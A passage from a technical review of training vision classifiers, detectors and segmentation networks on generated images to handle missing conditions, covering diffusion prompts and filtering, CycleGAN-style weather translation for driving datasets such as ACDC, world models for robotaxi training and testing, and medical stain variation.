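| Class name | 7.5 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 8.8 |
| Class name and broader category | 7.5 | 46.9 | 25.9 | 46.3 | 11.5 |
| Class name and definition | 7.5 | 47.9 | 24.7 | 41.2 | 12.2 |
| Class name and category, in a scene | 7.5 | 51.5 | 27.9 | 54.0 | 14.1 |
| Class name | 2.0 | 63.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
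| Class name and broader category | 2.0 | 63.4 | 39.2 | 61.9 | 14.9 |
| Class name and definition | 2.0 | 64.8 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 14.0 |
| Class name and category, in a scene | 2.0 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 21.9 |
| None (real photographs) | – | 87.4 | 39.1 | 58.4 | 25.6 |

Lowering the guidance strength from 7.5 to 2.0 raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12 to 20 points and improved results on every shifted test set, even though the images looked slightly worse. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with definitions in the prompts, the same change raised accuracy from 26.2% to 42.9%.

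Weaker guidance also produced better visual features. Sariyildiz and colleagues froze the networks trained on 1,000 classes and fitted simple classifiers to real images from ten other datasets. Average accuracy was 63.0% for the network trained on images generated with guidance at 7.5 and 68.4% with guidance at 2.0, compared with 66.5% for a strong network trained on real photographs. A network can evidently learn useful features from generated images even when it learns the original classes from them rather poorly.

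Two settings are not enough to find the best guidance strength. Weakening guidance should eventually produce so many mislabeled images that accuracy falls. Ravuri and Vinyals found a similar drop when they raised BigGAN-deep's truncation too far. But weak guidance doesn't guarantee variety, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues found newer generators repetitive even at a strength of 2.0.

### What to put in the prompt

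When prompted with only the class name "papillon", a dog breed, Stable Diffusion generated butterflies. The same name had also caused errors in Burg and colleagues' image search. A classifier trained on the generated images learns to label butterflies as papillons, without learning what the dog looks like. Sariyildiz and colleagues corrected the error by adding to the prompt either the broader category ("toy spaniel") or a definition from WordNet, the lexical database that supplies ImageNet's class names.

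Adding definitions to prompts also changed the style of some images. The prompt "pirate ship" tended to produce cartoons, and adding the definition made the results look more like photographs. This helped on ordinary photographs, but prompts with definitions gave the lowest accuracy of the four prompt types on sketches and renditions at both guidance strengths. Whether a cartoon ship is a mistake or useful variety depends on whether the developer needs photographs or drawings, so it makes sense to decide on the target conditions before cleaning up the images.

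The team wrote scene prompts that placed every class in each of 365 kinds of place, without checking whether the combinations made sense. Some of the images showed impossible scenes, and some left out the object. Even so, these prompts gave the best results on ordinary photographs at a guidance strength of 7.5. At 2.0 that advantage disappeared, perhaps because weaker guidance already supplied much of the same variety. The scene prompts remained clearly the best on ImageNet-A, though that test covers only some of the 100 classes.

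Captions of real photographs are a safer source of scenes, because each caption describes a combination that occurred. They helped the newer generators tested by Adamkiewicz and colleagues recover much of their lost accuracy. But captions of source photographs describe the source conditions. In Fan and colleagues' tests, error on sketches fell about half as fast with captions as with CLIP's templates, some of which mention drawings.

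A language model can write prompts for conditions that no source photograph shows, such as a sandstorm, but the generator may not be able to draw them. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* compared the prompts GPT-4 wrote for ALIA with the single-word prompt "nature" on Waterbirds, and the GPT-4 prompts consistently produced better classifiers. Sariyildiz and colleagues didn't test captions or scenes written by a language model, so their results don't show how these compare with definitions or random places.

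### Prompts and layouts for object detection

An object detector has to locate objects as well as name them, so its training images should also vary in where the objects are. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with layouts, which fix the position and outline of everything in the picture. They used Stable Diffusion XL, took prompts from captions of real images, and supplied layouts as edge maps through ControlNet. An existing detector, OWLv2, then labelled the generated images.

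The experiments covered 20 classes from each of four datasets, one of which shows defects in industrial products. The team trained a small detector on 32 to 512 real images plus ten generated images for each real one, and took the captions and edge maps from different places:

- When both came from the same few real images that the detector trained on, captions alone usually worked better than captions with edge maps.
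- When both came from a larger, separate collection of real images, captions with edge maps worked much better. Average precision was 34% higher than with the few real images alone, and up to 177% higher in the best case. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

The likely reason is that images made from one edge map all have the same object in the same place, while a caption lets the generator move it. Edge maps therefore need many different layouts. When the team took captions and edge maps from more real images but kept the number of generated images fixed, accuracy rose, and it rose faster with edge maps. This supports the idea that new scenes matter more than additional generated images, although the new scenes came from additional photographs.

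Those photographs also make the largest gains hard to interpret. A developer who had them could label them with OWLv2 and train on them directly, but the main comparison leaves this option out. Trabucco and colleagues intend the larger collection to stand in for a future program that can invent realistic layouts. They had labelled images and additional photographs from the same datasets as the test images, so they did not test a distribution shift.

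Layouts could suit a developer who wants to change the weather while keeping the existing boxes around cars. But an edge map from a clear day shows distant objects that dense fog would hide, so the generator must either draw them too clearly or ignore part of the map.

### Filtering by similarity and confidence

Developers can also generate freely and discard the failures. Many filters use CLIP to turn an image into a list of features u, turn something else into a list v, and calculate their cosine similarity:

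s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If v comes from a phrase such as "a photo of a papillon", the filter checks the image against its label, as Geng and colleagues' filter did. It can only catch errors that CLIP can detect, so it may miss the error in an image of an Airbus A320 with the wrong engines.

A filter based on a classifier's confidence, like those in ALIA and Diffusion Driven Balancing, can be more sensitive to small differences between classes but may reject correct images of unfamiliar conditions.

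Islam and Akhtar instead compare each generated image with the photograph it is meant to accompany. If the similarity is below the average for pairs of real photographs of that class, the program discards the generated image and makes another. They report that about 10% of their generated images did not match the originals.

This threshold is strict. If similarities are spread evenly around the average, a second real photograph of the same class would fail about half the time. Islam and Akhtar's initial prompt asked for heavy snow, and a snowy background will usually lower an image's similarity to a photograph taken in summer. The filter may therefore favour images with the least snow. Their full method reached 80.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 78.6% for DiffuseMix, but it also blends each photograph with its generated partner, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter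 alone.

A made-up example shows how a strict filter can discard correct but unusual images along with failures. A developer generates 1,000 images of papillons. Of these, 700 show a typical dog on grass or a sofa, 150 show a dog in an unusual setting such as snow, and 150 show a butterfly or no animal at all. CLIP gives the typical dogs the highest similarity to the label, and its scores for the dogs in unusual settings overlap with those for the failures.

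| Filter | Typical dogs kept | Unusual dogs kept | Wrong images kept | Share with wrong labels | Share of unusual dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 150 | 150 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Mild | 690 | 120 | 60 | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Strict | 500 | 15 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The mild filter removes 90 wrong images, but also 30 images of papillons outside their usual surroundings. Tightening it removes another 55 wrong images and another 105 of these unusual ones. The strict filter leaves the cleanest labels and would probably raise density while lowering coverage, but it leaves only 15 of the unusual images for training a classifier. For a developer preparing for snow, the mild filter is probably the better choice.

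Ranking the images from each prompt separately could reduce the loss. The filter would then compare images of dogs in snow only with others from the same prompt, and would keep the best of them even if they all scored lower than images of dogs on grass.

Some wrong images may do little harm. Sariyildiz and colleagues regard unrealistic images as a source of randomness in training, like the heavy distortions used in ordinary augmentation, and their low-guidance results are consistent with this. The argument is more convincing for scattered failures than for repeated ones, because errors don't average out if every image generated for "papillon", a dog breed, shows a butterfly.

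### Searching for images that the model gets wrong

A developer can also steer the generator towards images that are difficult for the current model, as Deliberate Practice does by raising the classifier's entropy. However, a generator can also raise the classifier's error by producing images that don't match their labels.

*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* describes a search for what it calls guided adversarial prompts. Like DA-Fusion, the method learns new tokens for the generator's vocabulary, but it adjusts them until the resulting images satisfy two aims. For a model f, a generated image x and its label y, it minimizes

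−L(f(x), y) + L_CLIP

where L is the model's ordinary loss. The minus sign makes the search look for images on which the model does badly. The second term uses CLIP to keep the prompt or its images close to the target conditions, which the developer can specify with a description or some unlabelled images.

To protect the labels in its classification tests, the method keeps the labelled animal's part of the photograph and repaints only the rest. This was not enough at first, because on iWildCam the search could raise the loss by painting an elephant next to a giraffe. The team then changed the search's aim from making the classifier wrong to making it unsure among all the classes, so adding another animal that the classifier would recognize no longer helps.

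Target access and results varied between the tests:

- On Waterbirds, the method had only written descriptions of the target, and the training set contained no mismatched birds. The search produced the missing waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and its images were the most useful when the developer added only a few. Without the CLIP term, the images fooled the classifier but did not resemble the target, and large numbers of them worked less well than images made with the prompt "nature".
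- On iWildCam, the method had 64 unlabelled images from each of four groups, covering day and night at the two test locations. A ResNet-50 reached 84.0% accuracy at those locations, compared with 72.9% when the added images came from a generic prompt for camera-trap photos.
- For depth estimation, in which a network judges how far away each part of a room is, the team also searched with no information about the target. The best version lowered the error on corrupted images by 15%, but raised it by 10% on ordinary ones.

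The iWildCam result is impressive but counts as domain adaptation, because the developer needs 256 images from the new cameras. The benefit also depended on which model was used to find the prompts. A ViT trained on images from prompts found with the ResNet-50 reached 72.6% accuracy, no better than the 73.1% it reached with the generic prompt. Prompts found with the ViT itself raised its accuracy to 77.2%.

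In the depth tests, describing the target helped with only some conditions. The prompt "fog" alone produced a light haze, and the adversarial search made it much denser. But Stable Diffusion could not produce camera noise from either the word "noise" or example images, so no search over its prompts could supply that condition.

#### Searching with no target data

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, assume that the developer has labelled images from one source domain and nothing from the target, not even a description. Their method works as follows:

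1. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce images that match the class name but differ from each other, then saves 32 of them per class as references.
2. It trains a classifier on the source images.
3. It adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss. A penalty applies if the generator gets worse at removing noise from the references, which discourages it from drifting away from the class.
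4. It generates 16 new images per class, trains the classifier on these and the source images, and returns to step 3, for eight rounds in total.

The table shows average accuracy (%) on domains or corruptions absent from the source data. PAPT, the team's earlier method, searches for new styles without feedback from the classifier.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
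| Ordinary | 49.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 68.9 |
| PAPT | 72.7 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 74.1 |
| PAPT++ | 73.4 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 82.3 |

PAPT and PAPT++ both greatly improved on ordinary training. PAPT++ added less than a point to PAPT on PACS and VLCS, so the search for difficult images contributed little there. The gain was eight points on corrupted CIFAR-10, where results varied by two to three points between runs. For a developer who has only photographs, PAPT++ was a point worse than PAPT on PACS with a ResNet-18 but almost seven points better with a ResNet-50.

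With the ResNet-50, PAPT++ averaged 79.4% on PACS, up from 66.9% with ordinary training. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* raised the average from 62.0% to 83.7% by generating images from prompts that named the missing styles. The training procedures differ, but the comparison suggests that a developer who can name the target should try naming it in the prompt before running a search.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound that makes the limits of such a search explicit. In simplified form, it is

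target loss ≤ worst loss on images the search may produce + L_max · ρ

where L_max is the largest possible loss and ρ is the total variation distance between the target images and the nearest distribution the search may produce. Training on difficult images can reduce the first term. It does nothing about ρ, which is large if the generator cannot depict the target conditions, and a developer with no target images cannot measure it. The references come from the generator too, so they offer no protection for a class that it always draws wrongly.

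#### Evolving a sequence of edits

*Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues, 2026) searches for a good combination of edits rather than for difficult images. Its program, EvoAug, can crop and recolour a photograph, redraw it from its edges, depth, colours or segments, or use a 3D model to rotate the object by 15 degrees. EvoAug has seven basic operations, including one that leaves the photograph unchanged. It starts with 14 sequences of up to two edits, with two sequences beginning with each operation. Over ten generations, it alters and recombines the sequences and keeps those that work best.

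With two or five labelled images per class, EvoAug judges a sequence by training on some of the images and testing on the rest. With only one, it can't do this, so it scores the edited images by

α · S − (1 − α) / d

S measures how well separated the classes are in a network's feature space, d measures how spread out the images within each class are, and α sets the balance between the two. Without the d term, the search tended to select edits that hardly changed the photograph.

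EvoAug gave mixed results when a ResNet-50 was trained with two images in each of five classes. On dog breeds, accuracy was 85.2% with EvoAug and 82.2% with AutoAugment, an established set of ordinary edits. On flowers, it was 73.7% with EvoAug, 86.6% with AutoAugment and 78.6% with randomly chosen EvoAug sequences. The random sequences did better there than the selected ones, so judging an edit on a handful of images is evidently unreliable.

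EvoAug had access to a few labelled images from the same dataset as the test images, and its main experiments included no distribution shift. A developer with labelled images only from sunny roads would have to judge edits on sunny-road images, where a sequence of edits that adds convincing snow may score no better than one that changes nothing.

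## Driving scenes in fog, rain and night, and from simulators

Driving is a practical test of whether generated images can supply conditions missing from the training data. Most driving footage comes from clear days, and recording more fog or snow means waiting for the weather. Images taken at night or in fog are also hard to label. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or person, so annotators have to outline everything in view, and in these images they often can't see the outlines.

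For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove the same Swiss routes twice, once in fog, darkness, rain or snow and once on a clear day. Annotators labelled what they could make out in the bad-weather or night image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in most of the rest. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for all 4,006 images. BDD100K, an older American dataset, has 10,000 images with pixel labels, but Sakaridis and colleagues found that only 1,346 of them show any of these conditions, and they consider those labels unreliable.

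A generator could avoid both costs by changing the weather in clear-day photographs that already have labels.

### Translation without matching pairs

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two separate collections of images, such as day and night photographs, without matched pairs. Pairs that match exactly except for the light would be the easiest way to teach a network to turn day into night, but they hardly exist because cars and people move.

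Let x be a daytime photograph and y a night-time one. A generator G turns day into night, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a night image is real. The adversarial loss is

L_GAN = E_y[log D(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

where E_y and E_x are averages over the two collections. Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it, until the translated images look like real night photographs. But the loss places no limit on which night scene a given day scene becomes. G could turn a busy junction into a convincing picture of an empty motorway, and the loss would be just as low.

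CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator, F, to turn night back into day, and adds a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. If G replaced the junction with an empty motorway, its output would not show where the cars had been, so F could not reconstruct the original image. The full loss adds the adversarial losses for both directions to ten times L_cyc.

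The method works best on changes of colour and texture. Zhu and colleagues converted between summer and winter views of Yosemite after training on about 2,100 photographs, but when they tried to turn dogs into cats, the network hardly changed the picture. This difficulty with changing shapes matters less for driving, because developers want objects to keep their shapes.

### How a translation spoils a label

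Labels can be wrong for a translated image even when the cycle-consistency loss is low. If G turns every tree into a building and F turns every building back into a tree, the round trip restores the original photograph, but the labels no longer fit the translated one. CycleGAN made a similar error when Zhu and colleagues used it to turn street photographs into label maps, sometimes swapping trees and buildings.

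Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017), in *CyCADA*, had the same problem when translating photographed house numbers into handwritten digits. The network could turn one digit into a convincing drawing of another and still recover the original on the way back. Their remedy is a semantic consistency loss. They train a classifier f on the labelled source images, freeze it, and penalize the generators when a translation changes the classifier's answer:

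L_sem = E_x[ℓ(f(G(x)), f̂(x))] + E_y[ℓ(f(F(y)), f̂(y))]

Here f̂(x) is the label to which f assigns the highest probability for the original image, and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. This stopped digits from changing at random. However, f was trained only on source images and can misclassify translated ones. When Hoffman and colleagues used this loss without the cycle-consistency loss, some digits still changed.

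Translating a street scene may also damage one object and leave the rest intact. *Generalization by Adaptation* (2023) reports that pedestrians and cars can disappear when a diffusion model restyles a complex street. The label map still marks a missing pedestrian's pixels as a person, so the segmentation network learns to label empty road as a person. If the generator adds a pedestrian on the road, those pixels keep the label "road", and the network learns to classify people as road.

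Such errors are hard to prevent with losses that average over the whole image, because a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers about 0.05% of a 2,048 by 1,024 image.

### From a video game to real streets

The best-known test of CyCADA starts from GTA5, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The target is Cityscapes, a dataset of real street images, mostly from Germany. Hoffman and colleagues translated the game images into the style of Cityscapes and trained a segmentation network on them with the original labels. They then ran a second adversarial step to make the network's internal features similar for translated and real images.

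The table gives results for the stronger of their two networks. The first measure is mIoU, the overlap between predicted and labelled regions averaged over 19 classes, and the second is the percentage of pixels classified correctly.

| Training | mIoU | Correct pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original game images | 21.7 | 62.5 |
| Original game images, features matched | 31.7 | 78.4 |
| Translated game images | 37.0 | 75.4 |
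| Translated game images, features matched | 39.5 | 82.3 |
| Labelled Cityscapes photographs | 67.4 | 94.3 |

CyCADA closed about 39% of the mIoU gap between training on game images and training on labelled images of real streets from Cityscapes. Its pixel accuracy looks better because roads, buildings and plants fill most of each image. Its IoU for riders was 14.7, compared with 55.2 for the network trained on Cityscapes.

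Hoffman and colleagues ran these segmentation experiments without the semantic consistency loss because they did not have enough memory for it. The translator tended to add a bonnet ornament at the bottom of the picture, presumably because the car that recorded Cityscapes had one. The ornament probably did no harm, but it shows that a translator can add objects that were not in the original.

These networks are now old, and the method had generous target access, since it learned the style of Cityscapes from 19,998 unlabelled photographs.

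### Drawing a street to fit a map

With text-to-image models, developers don't need to collect images from the target conditions, because they can specify the weather in a prompt. To keep the labels correct, they can start with a label map and generate an image that matches it.

Jia, Hoyer and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion for this purpose in *DGInStyle*. Their generator takes a style prompt, such as "night" or "rain", and a segmentation map, which fixes the position and outline of every road, car and person. The same map serves as the label for the finished image. A depth map can also preserve the scene's layout, but it specifies only shapes and distances, not what each object is. *Generalization by Adaptation* used depth maps and ControlNet to make objects less likely to vanish.

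*IELDG* (2025) reports that diffusion-generated street scenes may contain deformed structures or content that contradicts the labels, and that these errors can make a network trained on them generalize less well.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC makes it possible to check such methods against real bad weather. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues used it to compare several ways of preparing one segmentation network:

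| Training data | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|
| Labelled clear-weather photographs (Cityscapes) | 38.0 |
| The same, plus unlabelled ACDC photographs (best of eight methods) | 45.7 |
| 100 labelled ACDC photographs | 47.1 |
| 200 labelled ACDC photographs | 49.3 |
| 1,600 labelled ACDC photographs | 55.3 |

Labelling 100 photographs at 3.3 hours each takes one person about eight working weeks. This small set was more useful than any of the eight adaptation methods available at the time, most of which did not improve on the clear-weather network. Generated weather therefore has to outperform an alternative that takes fairly little labour wherever the developer can film the target conditions.

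Real data from a different kind of bad weather may also help. The next table shows the mIoU of a newer network, DeepLabv3+, trained on photographs of one condition and tested on all four.

| Test photographs | Trained on clear weather (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
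| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

The network trained on 400 photographs of rain scored 65.2 in fog, only 3.5 points below the network trained on fog itself. Darkness was harder to prepare for, as no network trained on daytime weather scored within 13 points of the one trained on night images.

Some of these gains are unrelated to weather, because all the ACDC photographs come from the same country and the same model of camera, while Cityscapes comes from elsewhere. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) has the same complication, since it trains object detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tests them on ACDC. Isolating the effect of weather would require clear training images from the same camera and region as the test images.

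#### Simulated fog

Developers can add fog to a photograph without a generative model. If d is the distance to whatever a pixel shows and β is the density of the fog, the standard formula is

foggy pixel = t · clear pixel + (1 − t) · fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

With β = 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its colour, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The method cannot move or remove objects, so the labels stay correct, but the result depends on a good estimate of distance.

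Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to Cityscapes photographs and keeps their accurate labels. Training on it was evidently not enough to prepare a network for real fog. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues on ACDC's real fog, a network trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6, while RefineNet trained on the clear Cityscapes photographs scored 46.4. A method that also used real photographs of fog in Zurich reached 51.2, and RefineNet trained on ACDC's own fog photographs reached 63.6.

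#### Generated weather against simple augmentation

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. Every training set includes labelled clear-weather photographs from ACDC itself, so the camera and region match those of the test images.

Their method gets matching pairs of images from CARLA, an open driving simulator. CARLA records the movements of every car and pedestrian during a clear-weather drive, then replays them in fog, in rain or at night. A GAN trains on these pairs and a few real clear-weather photographs, then changes the weather in real ACDC photographs. In some versions, a diffusion model first makes the simulator's images more realistic. The team found that the diffusion model drew some things badly, such as cyclists, so they blended the original simulator pixels back in where it was unreliable.

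Object detectors trained with the GAN's images reached an average precision of 33.9 on real bad-weather photographs, compared with 33.3 for simple augmentation, which shifts colours, blurs the image or overlays effects. When the diffusion step was included, average precision fell to between 32.5 and 32.8. Training on real bad-weather photographs gave 39.1.

Translating real photographs worked better than training on simulated streets. Without the GAN, adding CARLA's images directly gave an average precision of 29.9 across all conditions, and also adding diffusion-processed versions lowered it to 20.6. Simple augmentation of the real photographs gave 32.5. These results are some evidence that developers should use generators only to edit their real images.

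For segmentation, Shapiro and colleagues combined simple augmentation with images from two of their pipelines. Figures are mIoU.

| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Simple augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Simple augmentation and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
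| Real bad-weather photographs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

Shapiro and colleagues report that training with generated images scored 1.4 points higher overall than training on clear-weather photographs alone. But in the four conditions the generated images were meant to supply, adding them to simple augmentation made almost no difference. It helped noticeably only in clear weather. Real bad-weather photographs did better than generated images in all four conditions, by as much as 4.6 points in snow.

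Shapiro and colleagues point out that the real photographs add new objects and street layouts as well as new weather, so the comparison may slightly favour them. However, the team also gave the versions with a diffusion step some help by matching their colours to 20 unlabelled photographs of each kind of target weather.

Researchers also use synthetic weather to train detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained such detectors on synthetic bad weather and tested them on real rain, sleet, fog and snow. Its detector scored 2.7 to 3.6 points higher in average precision than a competing detector. Both were trained on synthetic weather, so the result favours one design over the other but does not show how either would compare with a detector trained on real bad weather.

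### World models for training

A world model is a generator that predicts how a scene will change over time, often in response to what the vehicle does. Developers can use it to train or test a driving system, and the two uses need different evidence. Training on generated scenes is worthwhile if the system then drives better on real roads, while testing on them is worthwhile if it exposes faults that would also occur on real roads, even if the scenes would make poor training data.

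NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, released in 2025, extends map-based control from single images to video. It can follow segmentation, depth or edge maps. A simulator can supply these maps exactly, and a prompt sets the weather and lighting, so a developer could turn one simulated drive into many videos.

*AutoAWG* (2026) trains a generator to make driving videos in bad weather. Because there were too few open videos to learn from, it turns each ACDC photograph into a 45-frame clip by cropping closer and closer around the point where the road meets the horizon, which imitates driving forward. It trains the generator on these clips and on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes.

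A company with no snow footage could use *AutoAWG* to make some, but the generator learned to produce snow from ACDC, whose labelled training photographs the company could use directly. A fair test would compare training on the generated footage with training on those photographs. It would test both on bad-weather footage from another source, since the generator was trained on ACDC.

In February 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo announced a more ambitious system, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and produces both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner). According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe the time of day and weather in a prompt. The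 model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded neighbourhood and snow on a road lined with palm trees. Its fleet had never encountered these scenes, but the huge and varied collection of videos used to train Genie 3 very likely contains snow and palm trees separately. The case for generation over retrieval is strongest for missing combinations like this one.

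The lidar data need more caution. Waymo uses further training to convert what Genie 3 learned from video into measurements that suit Waymo's scanner. This may work well for ordinary streets, but there is probably no real recording of a tornado from that scanner to compare with the generated data.

Waymo presents the model as a simulator, while Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes it as a way to train the driving system on rare scenarios. The Decoder notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The announcement therefore shows what Waymo can generate but is not evidence that the scenes improve the cars' driving.

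### World models for testing

The published evidence for testing is better, though on a smaller scale. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, changed the surroundings and weather that a driving system sees inside a simulator, while the simulator still calculated how the car moved. They used a segmentation network to compare the road before and after each edit, and discarded images in which the road's shape had changed too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the editing method. Inpainting did best because it leaves the road untouched.

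Diffusion models were too slow to run during a drive and could produce very different images from one frame to the next, so the team used the models' output to train a faster CycleGAN-type network. In 108 simulated drives, the new conditions exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions.

A badly drawn road could also confuse a driving system, so a high number of failures does not by itself make a good test. The validity check reduces this risk but does not show that the same failures would happen on a real road. The tests also changed only what the car saw, so snow, for example, did not make the road slippery.

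World models can also make other traffic respond to the car being tested. Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China and elsewhere, presented its Apollo World in November 2026 as an "examiner" for driverless cars, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). Older simulators replay a recorded drive, so if new software changes lanes a second earlier, the surrounding cars don't react. In a responsive simulation, they can brake or make room.

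Baidu still relies heavily on road tests. The head of its world model team said that each new version of the driving model goes through more than 700,000 kilometres of them with a safety operator. The company hopes simulation will take over more of this work.

### Failures in ordinary conditions

Waymo's cars have had trouble with conditions much more common than tornadoes. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column about world models, reports two recalls. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water. In late June, it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed.

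The May recall is striking because Waymo had advertised a flooded neighbourhood among its scenes in February. But the recalls do not show that the simulator failed, because Waymo has not said whether it trained or tested the recalled software on generated floods or construction zones. The column also cautions against treating the recalls simply as a defect in the world model.

The cause of such a failure determines whether more images could help. In the construction zones, a car might not have recognized that the road was closed, or it might have recognized the closure but given priority to avoiding another hazard. Generated images of cones and barriers could help with the first problem. The second is a planning error, which calls for training on decisions and their consequences.

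DoNews also describes research by Tsinghua University and a team in Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training that makes a driving model safer in some scenarios makes it less safe in others. A developer who adds generated flood scenes to the training data should therefore check that the car has not started braking for harmless puddles.

World Engine, a system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua, finds dangerous moments in real driving logs, reconstructs them as interactive scenes, and generates variations for both training and testing. For example, it could take a recorded wrong turn into a construction zone and vary the speeds, cone positions and surrounding traffic. Real logs give the generator a realistic starting point, but a danger has to occur on a real road before the system can vary it.

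## Medical images from unfamiliar scanners and of rare conditions

Developers of medical vision systems often have no training images from the scanners and laboratories of other hospitals, where the same tissue can look quite different. They also have few images of rare diseases, or of common diseases in small groups of patients. To imitate an unfamiliar scanner, a generator must change the look of an image without altering the tissue it shows. Generating images of a rare disease is a different task, because the generator must depict diseased tissue after training on only a few examples of it.

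Laboratories usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades vary with the chemicals, the procedure and the scanner, and this variation probably explains much of the drop that Koh and colleagues measured at a new hospital. MRI scans also vary because scanners differ and operators can choose between many settings, as *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* explains.

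A developer who wants to generate images in a particular hospital's style usually needs images from that hospital. A text-to-image model has had little chance to learn details such as the shade of pink that one laboratory's eosin produces, because there is no set phrase for that shade and web captions rarely mention such details.

### Searching the web for medical images

Retrieval has a similar problem, since the web has far fewer labelled tissue slides than photographs of dogs. *Training on Thin Air* (Zhou, Sahak and Ba, 2023) compared retrieved images with images from a generator adapted to medical data without using words.

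For each real training image, the method keeps Stable Diffusion fixed. In place of an encoded caption, it searches for the list of numbers c that best helps the model to remove noise from that image:

c* = the c that minimizes the average of ‖e − ê(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here z_t is the image's latent after t noising steps, e is the noise and ê is the generator's prediction of it. The method then adds a little randomness to c*, or blends it with the numbers for another image, and generates new variants.

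For the retrieval baseline, the team collected the images in LAION-5B that most resembled the real ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on each collection and tested it on real images from three medical datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best of three settings for retrieval.

| Training images | Tissue slides | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 29.9 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
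| Generated | 82.1 | 67.5 | 93.7 |
| Real | 89.6 | 67.5 | 96.4 |
| Real and generated | 92.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 |

Retrieval failed badly on all three datasets. It did much better on STL10, a set of photographs of common things such as aeroplanes and dogs, reaching 90.9% against 88.7% for the generated images.

Generated images compared less well with real ones on the medical datasets. The generator had learned from up to 500 labelled images per class from the same datasets, and a developer who has those images can train on them directly. Training on the real images worked better than training on generated ones for two datasets and equally well for the third. Combining real and generated images helped only on tissue slides. The images were only 28 × 28 pixels, and Zhou and colleagues think Stable Diffusion's autoencoder lost much of their detail.

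### Simple colour changes as a baseline

Before diffusion models, pathology researchers dealt with staining differences in two ways. Stain normalization recolours every image to match one reference, in training and in use. Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images so the classifier learns not to depend on colour.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared the two methods on four tasks, including the detection of tumours and of dividing cells. They trained every classifier on slides from a single Dutch hospital. Eight of the nine test sets came from elsewhere, and the ninth came from the same hospital but was stained and scanned differently.

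The table shows averages over the nine sets, calculated from the published results. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the results of adding small random changes to the strength of each dye, along with changes in brightness, contrast and shape.

| Stain normalization | AUC with rotations and flips only | AUC with colour augmentation |
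|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Colour lookup table | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Separation of the two dyes | 0.867 | 0.915 |
| Style-transfer network | 0.733 | 0.947 |
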